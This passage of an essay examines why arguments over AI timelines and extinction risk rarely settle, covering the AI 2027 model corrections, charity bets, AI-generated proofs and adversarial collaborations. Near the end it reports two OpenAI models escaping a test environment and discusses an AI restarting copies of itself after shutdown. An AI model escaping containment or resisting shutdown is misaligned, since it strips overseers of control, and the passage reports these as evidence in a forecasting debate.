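Later in 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admitted several errors. One was a bug in how the code estimated AI's contribution to research, and fixing it alone moved the median date by about nine months. Fixing all the errors found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and making some smaller improvements moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of such a coder arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500 under its scheme to reward people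 for finding mistakes.

The AI Futures Project did not accept titotal's main objection. It argued that an AI better than people at everything can complete any task a person can, however long it takes, so a curve measured in human working time ought to reach infinity. It now thought it should have given the accelerating curve more weight than the original 45%. The two sides also disagreed about whether a shaky model is better than none. titotal thought precise forecasts would make people overconfident. The AI Futures Project replied that people deciding whether to start law school have to make some assumption about the future anyway.

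Fixing the bug that titotal found moved the forecast by about nine months on its own, while the institute's eight weeks of polite discussion had barely changed the sceptics' estimates. In December, the AI Futures Project released a rebuilt model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. A main reason was that the project now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

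*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but objected to the word "bad" in its title. The word seems to have done little damage, perhaps because titotal and the model's authors had been courteous in private. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication and agreed to remove one of the arguments it attacked, and titotal called the authors "generally helpful and kind".

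### Putting money on it

In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning.

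A panel of judges will decide. Many people can do some of the tasks, such as understanding a new film or writing a legal brief without inventing cases. Three are much harder: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. Even if AI can do the other seven, Brundage needs one of these three to win, so the result may depend on the judges' taste.

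The bet still has a year to run. In January 2025, 54 forecasters answering *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting website Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance. Much has changed since then, so that figure is weak evidence of his chances now.

The odds of a bet show how much the bettors need to disagree. In August 2026 three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US economic output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. At these odds, MacAskill's side is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance is above 20%, so he could make the bet while thinking explosive growth unlikely, and Moll could accept it while thinking the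 chance is 10%.

Both sides agreed to measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession won't count. Other bettors have found their subject harder to define. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and a different Marcus admit that it's hard to say what counts as a crash. They chose revenue thresholds, including annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic and quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Shares in AI companies could therefore lose half their value without revenue falling below either threshold.

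A bet gives people a reason to state their claim precisely and makes it harder to forget a failed prediction. It doesn't give them new evidence. As far as the published terms show, none of these three bets has changed anyone's mind so far. People also can't usefully bet on extinction, because the winner couldn't collect.

### Why capability disputes end sooner

A single success can refute the claim that AI can't do something. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had found the proof. The next month it released an AI-generated proof about how many steps a computer needs to multiply two large grids of numbers. Many researchers had expected a different answer, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication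 Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

People can accept these results without trusting OpenAI, because it published the first proof, and the central result of the second, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Someone who discounts the company's claims because they think it exaggerates everything can run the check themselves, which they can't do with a report of a private test.

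However, a success doesn't show how often AI succeeds. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. There had been no progress on the main result of any of these problems for at least ten years. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. People can agree that the ten proofs are correct and still disagree about how useful the model would be to a mathematician with one particular problem.

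People can also shift the argument to another ability. The Washington Post reported that AI's mathematical abilities had startled many experts, who added that mathematics also depends on human taste and judgement in choosing problems. That may be true, but it is a different claim from saying that AI can't prove hard theorems, and that earlier dispute is over even if the same people are still arguing.

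Disputes about what AI can do tend to end when AI succeeds at the task. A failure settles much less, because a better model may succeed a few months later, so people who said "not yet" are rarely proved right conclusively unless they named a date.

Disputes over extinction have no similar test that comes early enough. Both sides expect most years to pass without a catastrophe, so one such year does little to settle the dispute. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause extinction in the next 75 years, with the risk spread evenly. After one year without a catastrophe, she should lower her estimate only to about 19.8%. If she expects most of the danger to come after AI surpasses people, a year before that point should change her estimate even less.

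Tests for dangerous abilities could provide earlier evidence, but they may be becoming less reassuring. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous capabilities. New benchmarks take so long to make that models may master them before they are finished. If so, the concerned group in the 2023 study may not get the reassuring results that would have changed its members' minds.

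### One result, two winners

Even a clear event can fail to settle a prediction if the wording was vague. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, and the prediction seemed to have failed. But in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the blog's author reported that the outcome was more ambiguous than it had first appeared.

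The joint prediction about new science has the same weakness. Someone who thinks it has already failed can point to the autumn's proofs, and a defender can reply that mathematics isn't science, or that people chose the problems, so the AI wasn't working "independently". The authors didn't say which meaning they had in mind.

The best crux in the Forecasting Research Institute's study may be no clearer. A reader of the study's summary on LessWrong asked whether an AI would meet the conditions if it could restart copies of itself after a shutdown, or whether it would also have to break into secure computing clusters, which the reader thought would normally take a team of engineers. The report in July 2026 that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment might therefore alarm one person, while another might think the conditions had not yet been met.

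Some disagreements turn out to be about what a measurement means. The AI Futures Project noticed that people arguing about METR's data used "time horizon" in two ways. Some meant how long a task takes a person, and others meant how difficult the task is in itself. An infinite horizon makes sense under the first meaning, since an AI could in principle do every task people can, but it sounds absurd under the second, because there are problems no machine could solve.

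One remedy is to name a judge, as a question in the 2022 tournament does by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The question will have a clear answer, but people who define AGI differently from Bostrom won't have to accept that answer as settling whether AGI exists.

### Scientists who worked with their opponents

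In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who popularised the method, said, "People don't change their minds." In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics, whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

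Nobody said the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five scholars complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Isch and colleagues knew of no project in which one side had openly admitted complete defeat. In many cases that admission wouldn't have been justified, because each theory held in some conditions and failed in others.

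These figures probably overstate how well the method works. All 29 scholars came from projects that had led to a publication or were close to one, and nobody who had abandoned a project replied. The scholars also judged for themselves whether they had changed. Two of the three researchers, Tetlock and Clark, have long promoted adversarial collaboration, and Tetlock also helped run the institute's AI study.

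Even so, most participants reported no personal conflict, most thought the work was better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, although nine of those had reservations. They recommended choosing an open-minded opponent, finding a neutral arbiter, and recording predictions and methods before collecting data. Some described the written agreement as almost a contract.

Onlookers may gain more from adversarial collaborations than the participants do. When a researcher tests her own theory, readers can't see the other choices she might have made. Arbiters reported seeing how each team, left alone, would have designed a study that confidently contradicted the other's. In one project, scholars found that their own analytical decision was partly responsible for the sharp conflict with an existing model. Because both sides help design the study, readers can't as easily dismiss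 the result as one camp's propaganda. Mayo, in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, discusses a proposal by Ceci and others that such projects could help restore trust in science. That hope is reasonable, but Isch and colleagues surveyed participants, not readers, so their findings don't show whether these projects restore trust.

Opponents can also agree on a test that avoids the main issue. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in a collaboration between researchers with rival theories of consciousness. They need an experiment about which every theory makes a prediction, but the theories may overlap only on minor points. If a theory then fails the test, its supporters can say the result hardly matters.

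The institute's AI forecasters had a harder task than most of these scholars because they could only identify questions that might be answered by 2030. Psychologists who disagree about memory, by contrast, can design an experiment and have results within a year or two. Three laboratories did this repeatedly in *How Do Scientific Views Change?*, testing how well people remember letters while doing arithmetic.

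### What the successes had in common

The disputes that were settled or narrowed had usually come down to a specific claim that outsiders could check. titotal only had to find errors in about 300 lines of code, not refute the idea that AI will soon surpass people. Mathematicians could check a claim without deciding whether OpenAI was trustworthy. The institute's participants knew far more about each other's views than most people arguing on X do, but they had no comparable claim to check.

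Deciding in advance what would count as a result also helped. The growth bettors did this when they excluded recoveries from recessions, and the scholars did it with their written agreements. Once the result is known, each side has a reason to prefer the definition that supports its own view.

People who made concessions could usually keep their main beliefs. The AI Futures Project accepted a bug fix and still believed that superintelligence might come soon. Because it had offered to pay for corrections, admitting an error also showed that the offer worked. Kapoor and Narayanan could say what would make their view fail without conceding that it had failed.

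Courtesy mattered less than these conditions. The institute's civil discussion changed the main forecasts very little, and a critique with an insulting title exposed an error of about nine months. But courtesy did help opponents work together long enough to examine the same evidence. Lifland read titotal's draft, and scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations ranked having a respectful opponent near the top of their advice.

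In the debate over extinction, researchers still lack a question that both sides consider important and that events will answer soon. Answering the best question the institute has found would close about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides, and the institute has invited readers to propose better ones.
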